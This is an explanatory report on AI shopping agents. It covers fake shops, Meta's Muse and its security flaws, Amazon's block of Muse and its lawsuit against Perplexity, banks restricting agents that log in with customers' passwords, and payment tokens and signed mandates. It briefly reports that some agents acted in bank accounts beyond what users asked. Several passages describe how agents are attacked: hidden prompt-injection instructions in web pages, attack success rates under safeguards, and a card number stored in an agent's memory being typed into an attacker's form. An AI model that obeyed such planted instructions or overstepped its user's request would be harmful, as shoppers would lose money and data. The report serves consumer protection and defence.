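Such databases help with known scams, but new sites take time to appear in them. Guardio says its fake Walmart took about 10 seconds to set up. The phishing page in its bank test had been online for several days, and Google's warning system still had not flagged it. An agent could avoid much of this risk by buying only from a list of approved shops, but honest small businesses not on the list would lose sales. As a compromise, it could buy freely from established shops and ask for approval before buying from any others.

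Developers try to defend against hidden instructions by separating a user's request from the content of web pages. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses "spotlighting", which isolates untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, along with stricter system prompts and filters that look for attacks. Anthropic trains its models to resist such instructions, adds classifiers (separate AI systems that scan for attacks) and pays experts to try to break them.

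These layers reduce successful attacks but do not stop them all. In Anthropic's browser test, improved safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 13.8% to 1.9%, while the older safeguards had cut it only to 10.8%. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment and could adapt. Protection also depends heavily on the task. According to VentureBeat's figures, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but most attackers succeeded when it operated a computer through its screen, even with safeguards. Shopping through a website is closer to the second situation. PYMNTS described an attack success rate of about 1% as a meaningful risk that Anthropic had not eliminated.

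The agent can also ask the user before it pays. This would have prevented the purchases Comet completed by itself, provided the user noticed the problem. A message such as "Buy running shoes, £139?" doesn't help the user notice a fake shop. The user would need to see the full web address, the name of the company that will receive the money, and a note if the shop is new or the agent has found little about it.

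Confirmation protects shoppers less when agents ask too often, because people get used to pressing "yes". It also can't protect a shopper who finds the fake shop convincing, as the customers of the copied shoe shops presumably did. An agent that has to ask about every order can't buy shoes overnight, which is part of what its developers promise. Asking only about unfamiliar shops or large amounts would keep some of the convenience, but the shopper would then depend on the agent to recognise an unfamiliar shop.

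### Whether agents can catch scams that people miss

People are not very good at spotting fakes either. Which?'s *Don't let fake AI images ruin your Christmas shopping* describes research in which the bank Santander used AI to create 10 social media advertisements. Three quarters of Britons could not correctly identify a fake one, and only one in 10 felt very confident they could.

An agent has some advantages in spotting fake shops. It can read a web address letter by letter, look up its registration date and search for complaints. It can do this for every purchase, even a £12 phone case that a busy person wouldn't research. Ask Silver's scam checker runs on AI. Amazon has added a similar feature to its shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping, which lets customers ask whether a message supposedly from Amazon is genuine. According to AARP's *What to Know About Amazon’s New Scam Detection Tool*,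 the tool can answer that a message appears genuine, is a scam or can't be verified. A "can't be verified" answer would be useful in a shopping agent too, if the agent then declined to pay.

The tests already described show signs of this ability. Comet refused to buy from the fake Walmart in some runs, Claude Opus never bought the fake deal, and ChatGPT warned users, though in only 24% of its answers that contained a risky site.

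Santander tested whether people could spot fake advertisements, while Manic's article is about AI models and a fake deal, so the two results don't show whether people or agents are better at avoiding scams. A fair comparison would show people and agents the same mix of genuine and fake shops and ask each to buy something. It would also count genuine shops refused as well as fake shops paid, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect safety score by buying nothing.

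Even if agents are better than people on average at spotting fake shops, their mistakes could be more concentrated. A fake shop that fools one person may look wrong to the next. Millions of people may use the same agent, and a shop that fools it once will probably fool it again until the developer fixes the fault. But a single fix can then protect everyone who uses the agent, which no public advice campaign can do.

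### Demonstrations and recorded losses

Most of this evidence comes from demonstrations. Guardio built its own shop, Podqi asked prepared questions, and LayerX and the University of Washington attacked browsers to find their weaknesses. These tests show that fraud can work on an agent, but they don't measure how much money shoppers have lost.

At least one real loss after an AI recommendation has a named source, a Tom's Guide reporter who used ChatGPT to shop and ended up paying a fake swimwear shop. The reporter made the purchase personally, so the loss came from a chatbot's bad advice followed by a human mistake. The fake shops that Ask Silver found worked the same way. Neither Ask Silver nor National Trading Standards has said how much money was involved.

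Santander's customers alone lost £16.7 million to purchase scams in one year, according to Which?, but that figure doesn't separate out purchases involving AI. No comparable figure exists for payments that agents made to fake shops on their own.

This absence is only weak evidence that agents are safe. Purchases by AI agents still seem rare, judging by Stripe's order figures, although CBS News writes of millions of Americans who use agents to buy things. A shopper may also wait weeks before deciding that a parcel isn't coming. Bank fraud reports have no obvious place to record an agent's involvement. The issuer may not know about it, and a customer who reports missing shoes may not think to mention it. The six banks' proposal on disclosure would let issuers identify agent payments and compare the rate of purchase scams among them with the rate among ordinary payments.

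## Meta's Muse agent, its security flaw and Amazon's block

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, two weeks before the six banks published their principles. By late November it was placing more than half of the agent orders on Forter's network. Many of the banks' concerns therefore depend on how this one product pays, what data it stores and which shops allow it.

Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a chat much like a text thread, in which users can name their agent and give it an avatar. Muse can check email, manage a calendar and book a restaurant. It keeps working after the user closes the app and returns to the user when it needs approval.

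Muse runs on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on Meta's servers. Each user has a separate virtual machine, which has its own browser and holds the user's data and the login details for any connected service. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), a second agent called Sentinel runs on the same machine and must approve anything Muse sends to the internet.

### How Muse pays

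Suppose an American shopper asks Muse for size 8 running shoes at no more than $150. Muse reads shop pages in its browser, finds a pair, shows the total price in the chat and waits for the shopper to approve the purchase. It can then pay with Link, a digital wallet run by Stripe. At the more than one million businesses that accept Link, Muse uses the payment method the shopper has saved in the wallet. For other shops, Stripe says, Link issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase.

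This design deals well with the most concrete risk in Reuters' account of the banks' warning, which is that agents ask for card details and type them into websites. A thief who stole the virtual card's number from the shoe shop could not use it anywhere else.

In Forter's November data, four in five agent orders went through shops' own pages. If all of Muse's orders did so, Muse placed about two thirds of those orders. Many of them probably used a single-use number or a saved Link account, so the move to ordinary checkout pages may have exposed far fewer real card numbers than it seems.

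Muse's approval step also fits the results of Accenture's survey. People were much more willing to let an agent choose a product if they could check the choice before paying than to let it buy alone. Muse's popularity therefore doesn't show that people have stopped objecting to unsupervised spending.

Meta says Muse is the first agent covered by Link's purchase protections. These include free cover for lost or damaged items and free returns on eligible purchases, which would help a shopper whose agent ordered the wrong size. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* says the documentation behind the claim does not quite match the launch.

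### How many people use it, and for what

Muse had 2.5 million downloads in its first 13 days, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower cited in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026). It overtook ChatGPT to reach the top of Apple's App Store 10 days after launch, according to *Meta’s Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (PYMNTS, 2026).

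On 21 October, six weeks after the launch, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, Associated Press). Accounts are a stricter measure than downloads, but the figure doesn't show how many people still use Muse or have bought anything with it.

People use Muse mainly for shopping, according to *Meta says shopping is Muse’s primary use case* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg had to get Stripe to raise credit limits because demand was so high.

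"Shopping" here probably means looking for products much more often than paying for them. Muse pays through Stripe's wallet, so most of its purchases over the long Black Friday weekend should be among the roughly 90,000 agent orders that Stripe handled. Even if Muse had placed all of them, that would be fewer than one order per 100 accounts.

Meta has promised not to share people's conversations with its advertising systems, and The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* reports that Muse contains no advertising. But Osmonbekov writes that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, which would give Meta a reason to favour shops that pay it. Wu and colleagues simulated this kind of conflict of interest with airline commissions, but nobody has published a similar test of Muse.

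### The flaws that researchers found

The vulnerability that led Meta to change its safety warnings came to light in late September. An outside researcher had reported it through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays people who privately disclose security flaws. An attacker could have used it to get into a user's virtual machine, according to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026). Reuters, citing the technology publication The Information, adds that Meta at first rated the flaw SEV-2, its third-highest severity level.

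The virtual machine holds the logins for connected services, so an intruder might have been able to read a user's email, which single-use cards do not protect. The intruder might also have been able to buy something, depending on how strictly Meta and Stripe enforce the approval step when someone else controls the agent.

Meta responded with clearer safety warnings in Muse, according to The News International's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026). These warnings may persuade people to connect fewer accounts, but they don't repair the flaw. Reuters's description of what an attacker could have done is not evidence that anyone did it or that any user lost data or money.

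A different flaw, in Muse's Mac app, became public on 21 September. Patrick Wardle, a security researcher formerly at the US National Security Agency, found that malicious software already running on a user's Mac could change a hidden setting in the app. The change redirected the app's dictation traffic and captured the authentication token, the digital pass that controls the agent. In a demonstration, Wardle used a compromised session to locate a linked iPhone in Barcelona. Meta removed the setting within a day, according to Columbus. Because the attack only worked on an infected Mac, it put fewer people at risk than a flaw anyone could exploit remotely.

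Two more problems emerged later:

- Just before the launch, Meta hurried to fix a flaw that could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal databases at Meta, according to Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*.
- In November, researchers described a chain of flaws that could expose a user's private chats through a single malicious web page, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, reported.

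The November finding matters most for shopping, which constantly takes an agent to unfamiliar pages.

The four flaws reported in Muse in under three months show that keeping card numbers from the agent solves only part of the problem if the same machine stores the user's other logins. They do not necessarily mean Muse is less secure than its rivals, since a popular new product attracts researchers and Meta pays them to look for flaws.

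### Why Amazon shut Muse out

Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of Sunday 20 September, after Meta declined its request to remove Amazon's store from the agent. Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating terms that customers had accepted. Bishop (2026) first reported the block in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, and gave Amazon's reasons as security, privacy and transparency.

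*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes Amazon's complaints in more detail. Amazon said that Meta never told it Muse would use the store, that the agent didn't identify itself while browsing, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon also accused Muse of scraping account data. It argued that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and so show people products without taking their shopping history into account.

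Meta did not reply to the news organisations that asked about the block. It had already said in its launch announcement that Muse "has no visibility into people’s passwords or payment methods". Passwords go into secure storage, and Muse can use them from there without seeing them.

The two companies' statements about passwords are compatible. Meta denies that its AI model can read passwords, while Amazon objects that Meta's system stores them. Meta's announcement confirms that it does, even when people type the passwords into Muse's browser themselves. The companies still disagree about whether that storage is safe enough, and the flaw reported later that week gave Amazon's concern some support. Amazon had already imposed its block when the report came out, so the report can't have prompted it.

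The complaint about identification resembles the banks' proposal, made two days later, that agents should have to disclose their involvement in a transaction. Amazon blocked Muse without that disclosure, but a smaller shop with less sophisticated detection might not be able to.

Within days, Meta announced retail partners for Muse, and Amazon was not among them, according to Tiarsmith's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Shopping Bot, So Zuckerberg Cut A Deal* (2026). Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*.

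The block was still in place in late November, although the companies were discussing how to end it. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks, who said the main issues were search results and advertising. The companies had also not settled how Muse would connect to Amazon's store. It was unclear whether they would reach a deal, which would probably need both chief executives' approval.

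### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon had already gone to court to block another agent, the one in Perplexity's Comet browser. The companies' public dispute over it began in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). A lower court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stopped Comet from buying things on Amazon for its users while the case continued.

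On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled that order. It found that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity's tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). The court reasoned that the user accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). It also said the ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*).

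Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. It accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and it relied on contract law instead of hacking law, Constantin reports.

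Rijo concludes that retailers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. That goes somewhat further than the ruling in which Amazon lost a court order against Perplexity, which was an early decision in one case and binds only courts in the western states. The ruling also doesn't require shops to serve agents, so Amazon was still able to block Muse with software six weeks later.

The court's reasoning may also fit Muse less well than Comet. Comet is a browser that people install on their own computers, so it is natural to say that the user visits Amazon. Muse's browser runs on Meta's servers and keeps running after the user closes the app. A court could still decide that the user is the visitor, because Muse acts on the user's instructions, but Amazon would have a better argument that Meta is visiting too.

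Relying on contract has a drawback for Amazon because its terms of use bind the customers who accepted them, as stated in the message on its site. The most direct penalty for a breach would be to restrict a customer's account, but Amazon has little reason to punish people who are trying to buy from it.

### Whether a shop may turn an agent away

The banks' principle of choice supports users' decision to use Muse and also Amazon's decision to block it. Which decision should prevail depends partly on whether an agent is more like a business that stands between the shop and its customer or a tool that the customer uses.

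Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared Muse to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, and said that such services should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". A restaurant can decline to appear in a delivery app without proving that the app is unsafe. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Comet treats an agent more like a browser, and a shop can't normally tell customers which browser to use. Meta's planned fee on sales would make Muse look more like a delivery app, because a company that charges merchants for orders is doing business with them.

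Amazon has a serious security reason to block Muse. Customers' accounts hold saved cards, addresses and years of orders, and someone who stole the logins an agent stores could reach all of it. Amazon would then have to deal with the fraudulent orders and angry customers, though it had no control over how Meta stored the passwords. A cautious retailer with no advertising business might well have blocked Muse for the same reason.

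The commercial reasons are at least as strong. Amazon's advertising is a $68.6 billion business, Herrera reports, and shopping agents could bypass the ads on its pages. Allouah and colleagues' results for "Sponsored" labels suggest that this risk is real. Amazon executives also worry that agents will weaken the company's relationship with its customers, and Amazon has its own AI shopping products to promote. *Amazon's fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) treats the dispute as a contest over who owns the customer relationship and how money will change hands.

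Amazon has very little to lose from shopping agents now. Stripe recorded about $20 million in agent orders over the long Black Friday weekend, as much as Amazon's advertising brings in every two and a half hours. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that few customers buy through outside agents because the experience is worse than going to a retailer directly. Amazon could lose more in the future. Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that agents could handle $190 billion to $385 billion of American online spending by 2030, or 10% to 20% of the market.

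The talks point towards the commercial explanation for Amazon's block. If passwords were the main obstacle, the companies would probably spend most of their time on a safer way to log in, but Herrera's sources instead name search results and advertising. Jassy has said that outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value", which sounds more like a commercial condition than a safety one. Still, how Muse would connect is also unresolved, and Amazon could have a genuine security concern and also want payment.

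Either way, shoppers who rely on Muse may miss a lower price on Amazon, though they can still visit the site themselves. If Amazon sells the size 8 shoes for $120, Muse may recommend a pair at $139 from another shop, and the shopper could easily believe that Muse had compared the whole market. Muse could reduce this harm by naming the shops it couldn't search, which would also serve the banks' principle of transparency.

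The dispute is a harder test for the banks' principle of interoperability. Muse can already read an ordinary shop page and pay with a virtual card, but it lacked permission to shop on Amazon. A shared technical format alone would not have changed that. A private deal between Amazon and Meta would let Muse in, but a small company with a better agent and nothing to offer Amazon in return could still be shut out.

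Policymakers could let shops refuse any agent for any reason. This rule would be simple and would suit small shops that don't want the trouble, but it would let a retailer as large as Amazon decide which agents are worth using. Forcing shops to accept every agent would be worse, because they could not keep out one that stores passwords carelessly. Policymakers could instead let a large shop set conditions that an outsider can check, such as identification, safe logins and a limit on how fast an agent loads pages, and require it to admit any agent that meets them. This would address the security reasons for refusing agents, but the shop would bear the loss of advertising income unless the rules let it charge agents for access, and those charges could end up in the prices shoppers pay.

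## Agents that hold card details and bank logins

Amazon objected to Meta storing its customers' passwords. Three weeks after Amazon blocked Muse, the largest American banks made a similar complaint about AI agents that log in to bank accounts. A bank password is riskier to share than a shop password because it can expose a customer's salary, debts and savings, and may let whoever holds it move money.

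### What the banks found

On 22 October 2026, Axios reported, relying on unnamed sources, that major US banks were detecting unapproved AI agents inside customers' accounts. Slashdot's *Unvetted AI Agents Are Accessing US Bank Accounts* (2026) quotes much of the article. Some agents appeared to do things their users had not asked for, and bank executives called the situation horrifying. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley were restricting agents. *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026) also names Wells Fargo.

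Axios called the agents "unauthorized" because the banks had not approved them. In many cases customers themselves had given an agent their username or password, against the bank's terms, as Axios reporter Madison Mills explained in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*.

Banks noticed some agents because they contacted call centres. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* mentions agents that called a bank directly. Agents that log in as the customer are harder to detect. If someone enters the right password and moves $500 into savings, the bank may not know whether the customer did it, an agent did it on request, or an agent misread a question about savings as an instruction. Axios's sources said many banks could not tell. Panellists in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* blamed defences that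 banks had built for people, not for software using a customer's own credentials. A bank can count only the agents it recognises, so the true number may be higher.

The clearest figures come from Charles Schwab, a brokerage with tens of millions of client accounts. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said Schwab might see "a particular AI agent" try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week, and blocked it (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) identifies that agent as Muse. These are very few attempts for a firm of Schwab's size, and one agent that keeps retrying could account for several of them. Wurster also said few clients seemed interested in handing over their logins.

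Reports on JPMorgan's restrictions named Muse and Instinct, another personal agent, as examples of agents the bank wanted to keep out. Being named is not evidence that either one acted in an account against its user's wishes.

None of these reports describes a customer who lost money or a bank whose data leaked. Morgan Stanley said it had no evidence of "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", according to Barmann, but it still banned outside access. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, notes that nobody had verified Axios's most alarming claims and that the blocks began a week before the article. The October case is good evidence that customers share bank passwords with agents, but it does little to show that agents have misused them. Barmann links the banks' fear to incidents elsewhere in which AI agents broke into a company's systems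 and reached government websites.

### Blocks, new contracts and Meta's answer

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced the bank's policy on 13 October and said that letting in any outside agent would be too risky for clients and the bank. A JPMorgan spokesperson quoted in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) said the bank turns away agents that use customers' login details but supports data sharing through open banking providers. In open banking, a bank shares account data with another company at the customer's request.

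Citi also stops outside agents from logging in or making transactions, while Bank of America limits their access to deposits until it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. In *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, Albu (2026) adds that Bank of America wants a person to approve any money leaving an account. The bank is also working with agent companies so that customers can trace money an agent has moved.

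By early November, Bank of America had formally warned customers not to give AI agents their logins, according to *뱅크오브아메리카, AI 에이전트에 로그인 정보 넘기지 말라 경고…JP모건은 이미 차단* (송, 2026). Only three weeks earlier, the bank had signed the six banks' statement in support of agentic commerce. The two positions are compatible because a card purchase comes with chargeback rights, while a transfer out of a deposit account can be very hard to recover.

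송 (2026) reports in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* that Citi, PNC and Citizens have also changed their contracts, and that Citi's new terms treat whatever an outside agent does with a customer's access as the customer's own act, even if someone hacks the agent. Wells Fargo made a similar change that took effect on 24 November, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, sums up the banks' message as "Stop giving AI agents your financial details".

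Meta declined to tell Hong whether Muse could still help with people's finances if more banks blocked it. It pointed instead to Poppy, a standard it is developing with Sierra, an AI customer service company. Under Poppy, an agent would identify itself to a company and get the customer's permission before acting. According to Beliūnas, some of the banks that block agents are helping to design the standard. Poppy would help a bank distinguish an agent from a customer, but it would not limit what data the agent's operator stores.

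### Where a card number goes

When a shopper types card details into a chat so that an agent can buy running shoes, several systems handle those details, and each may keep a copy.

When a shopper types a card number into a chat, the app sends it to the operator's servers, where the model reads it as ordinary text. Unless the operator filters it out, the number stays in the chat history, where someone who steals the shopper's chat password or picks up an unlocked laptop can find it. Card industry rules forbid shops from keeping the security code after the issuer approves a payment, even in encrypted form, but an ordinary chat history keeps the code if the shopper typed it.

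Many agents also have a memory that carries facts from one conversation to the next. Remembering that a shopper takes size 8 is useful, but a badly designed agent could also save the card number, and that copy might survive after the shopper deletes the chat. Hidden instructions in a web page could then tell the agent to type the number into an attacker's form.

The agent places the order in a browser, which may run on the operator's computers. Screenshots, error logs and backups can capture the card number, and employees or contractors who review conversations to improve the service might also see it. If the agent has logged in to the shop, its browser also holds a session cookie, a small piece of data that keeps the login active. A thief who copies the cookie may get into the account without a password or a one-time code. The flaw that an outside researcher found in Muse in September could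 have exposed this kind of data. A break-in at the operator could affect many shoppers at once, rather than the one affected by a stolen chat password.

The agent then enters the card details in the shop's checkout form. A legitimate shop passes them to its payment processor, as it would for any buyer, but a fake shop keeps them. Malicious code on a legitimate shop's payment page can also copy them.

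A card saved with a shop is usually less useful to a thief. Many shops leave the full number with their payment processor and keep only a payment token. Someone who breaks into the shopper's account may be able to place orders there, but normally sees only the card's last four digits and cannot use it elsewhere.

Shops are not always careful with card details either. Hong cites a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, about criminals who allegedly used three AI agents to breach at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them. Keeping card details out of a chat gives thieves one less place to find them, but it doesn't protect the copies that shops hold.

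### What the agent's operator may keep

An agent's operator can misuse purchase data even if no one steals it. Under Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, information a customer shares with an outside AI tool is covered by the tool provider's privacy practices and terms. The customer therefore has to rely on the provider's promises instead of the bank's.

Those promises vary. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in 2025, it said it gave merchants only the details they needed to complete the order. It also said its ChatGPT agent did not collect what users typed while they controlled the agent's browser. A shopper who took over the browser to enter a password therefore had more protection than one who typed it into the chat.

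Retention periods for ordinary conversations also differed under the companies' 2025 terms. OpenAI generally removed deleted chats within 30 days, and could train its models on consumers' conversations unless they opted out. Anthropic could keep conversations for up to five years if the user allowed training on them, and for 30 days if not. Google kept Gemini activity for 18 months unless the user changed the setting. Deleting a conversation does not delete the records a purchase leaves elsewhere, such as the order confirmation in the shopper's email and the payment record in a digital wallet.

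Meta's promise about advertising covers people's conversations with Muse, but Muse also receives data from elsewhere. Users can connect it to their accounts through Plaid, a company that links apps with banks, and share their balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage information, Hong reports, though an agent doesn't need this information to buy something like running shoes.

Such data could also affect which shoes the agent recommends. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more often to users whose jobs suggested a high income. An agent connected to a bank account could see the user's income instead of inferring it from a job title. Nobody has shown that Muse or any other large agent uses bank data this way, but an operator that earns a commission would have a reason to.

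### Passwords compared with permission

Screen scraping means reading or operating a website through its ordinary pages, often with the customer's own login. Long before AI agents existed, budgeting apps used the username and password a customer gave them to log in and copy the balances from the page. Those older scrapers followed a fixed script, so they mostly did one job, but an AI agent can work out how to use any page it reaches, including the one for sending money.

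Open banking lets customers share account data with an app without giving it their bank password. To let an agent check whether there is enough money for a pair of shoes, the customer presses "connect", which opens the bank's own login page. The bank checks the customer's identity, asks which accounts to share, and issues a digital key that lets the agent's provider, or a company such as Plaid, read the chosen data.

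Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions* cover what information the bank will share with an outside company, what that company can use it for, and how to end the connection.

| | Password given to an agent | Read-only connection through the bank |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can see | Everything on the customer's pages | The accounts and data the customer chose |
| What it can do | Whatever the customer can do, unless the bank asks for a further check | Read data |
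| What the bank sees | A login that may look like the customer's | A known company using its own key |
| How the customer stops it | Changes the password and ends active sessions | Withdraws permission |
| What a thief could take | The login, and possibly the money | The data already copied, and a key the bank can cancel |

The banks' restrictions largely follow this division. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America and Schwab refuse to let outside agents move money but let authorised connectors read balances. A bank can therefore block Muse's browser without blocking all of Muse's financial features.

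A read-only connection protects a customer's money better than their privacy. A year of transactions can reveal a person's rent, medical bills and political donations. Once the operator has copied those records, the customer can block access to new ones but must rely on the operator to delete the copies.

### Section 1033 and the price of access

Britain, the EU, Australia and New Zealand require banks to share account data with approved companies when a customer asks. Four of the six banks behind the September warning are based in those places. US law gives customers a similar right, but the country has struggled to put it into practice.

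Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 entitles consumers to their financial data in a usable electronic form. The act defines a consumer to include "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for a person. Congress was not thinking of software, so it is debatable whether a company that runs an AI agent can claim the data on a customer's behalf.

In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, completed a rule to enforce the right. It required banks to share data free with companies the customer had authorised. Those companies could collect and use only what they reasonably needed for the service, and targeted advertising did not count as part of it. Banking groups sued immediately.

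In 2025, under new leadership, the bureau decided to rewrite the rule. It asked for views on who may act as a consumer's representative, whether banks may charge fees, and how to protect security and privacy. That October, a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule while reconsidering it. A year later, Albu still listed regulatory clarity among the concerns behind the banks' limits on agents.

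The dispute over fees became urgent in July 2025, when JPMorgan told data companies that it planned to charge for access to its customers' data. Financial technology firms replied that the data belonged to customers and that fees could drive small apps out of business. JPMorgan said that secure connections cost money to run and that the data companies profited from them. By November 2025, it had signed new agreements with the companies, including Plaid, that made more than 95% of the requests for its customers' data.

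The fees also affect security. An agent that logs in with a customer's password pays the bank nothing, so a high price for the approved connection makes scraping more attractive. A bank can block scraping, as JPMorgan now does, but if it also sets the price of the approved connection, it has a great deal of control over which agents its customers can use.

### Protecting customers or protecting deposits

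That control underlies the main objection to the banks' security argument, which is that they use it to keep competitors away from customers' money. Albu reports that American lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into higher-paying products. A customer who moved $10,000 from an account paying almost no interest to one paying 3.5% would earn about $350 more a year, and the bank would lose a cheap source of funds.

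Banks are also building rival products. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan is developing Smart Cash, a tool for moving customers' spare money, and that Schwab is introducing an AI assistant called Charley. In September, Beliūnas predicted that big banks would block unidentified agents, build their own and later sell access. By late October, he judged that they had done the first two and were negotiating the sale of access. Schwab's shares fell more than 6% in a single session because investors saw Muse as a commercial threat, according to Cohen.

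If many agents moved money out of the same bank on the same day, the bank could run short of cash, which could hurt its other customers as well as its shareholders. That risk to the bank's stability has little to do with whether an agent will steal from the customer who uses it or lose that customer's money.

Schwab and JPMorgan would have good reason to block shared passwords even if they had no AI assistants of their own to promote. A password gives an agent far more access than most tasks require, and the bank often cannot tell who is using it.

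Barring all outside agents from moving money is harder to justify on security grounds alone, because other firms have found ways to limit the danger. Since May, the trading app Robinhood has let customers connect outside agents that can trade shares and make card purchases without the customer approving each transaction. American Banker notes that Robinhood isolates the funds an agent can use, sets limits and provides a kill switch, but leaves the risk with the customer. Scalable Capital, a German online bank, allows trades through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, but users must approve them and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money.

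Schwab takes a middle position. Some of its clients already trade through AI models, but Schwab controls the login and does not allow the model to move money. A bank could go further and let an approved agent transfer up to $500 between a customer's own accounts if the customer confirms it in the bank's app. A mistake would then be fairly easy to reverse.

If banks offer such transfers only through their own assistants, the commercial explanation for the blocks will look much stronger. Bank of America's work with agent companies on liability suggests that it may eventually give some of them access. Small developers would still need affordable terms. Otherwise, customers would mostly have to choose between their bank's agent and those of a few large technology companies.

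## Payment tokens and signed records of what the shopper asked for

An agent doesn't need the shopper's bank password to buy running shoes, and with a payment token it doesn't need the card number either. A digital signature can show a shop which agent is contacting it, and a signed mandate can record what the shopper allowed. Card networks and technology companies have developed all three tools, which are the main technical answer to the banks' calls for security and an audit trail.

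### What a payment token does

When a shopper adds a card to an agent's wallet, the wallet's operator asks the card network for a token, a number that substitutes for the card number. The network checks with the bank that issued the card, which may ask the shopper to approve the request in its app. The network then sends back the token and keeps the link to the real card in its own systems. At checkout, the wallet sends the token with a code that works for one payment. The network checks the code, swaps the token for the card number and passes the payment request to the issuing bank.

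A thief who copies the token doesn't have the next one-time code, and the issuer can cancel the token without replacing the card. Phone wallets such as Apple Pay have worked this way for more than a decade.

Tokens for agents can also carry spending limits. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes tokens in the Agentic Commerce Protocol that restrict the amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry time. OpenAI and Stripe published the protocol alongside Instant Checkout.

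Such a limit prevents large overpayments. Mastercard cites a viral video in which an agent agreed to pay $400 for a loaf of bread. A £150 limit on the token would have blocked that payment, but it would still allow a £149 payment for the wrong shoes because the token doesn't record what the shopper wanted.

### How a shopper signs limits in advance

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is the most fully documented design for recording what a shopper allowed. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases made while the shopper is away. AP2's current rules are in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*.

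Suppose a shopper asks an agent to buy size 8 running shoes while they sleep, from any of three named shops, for at most £150, by Friday. The agent first turns the request into a set of limits, which it can't approve itself. It passes them to what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that runs on ordinary software with no language model, so the shopper reads the actual limits rather than a chatbot's summary.

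The shopper approves with a fingerprint, and the phone signs the limits with a private key, a secret number that never leaves the device. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone later changes a £150 limit to £180, the signature no longer matches. The signed limits also include the agent's public key, so another agent that steals a copy can't use them.

During the night, the agent finds a suitable pair for £139. The shop sends a signed order with the product, price and terms. The agent then uses its own key to sign two short documents, one authorising the order and the other the payment. In AP2, the limits are "open" mandates and these final documents are "closed" ones.

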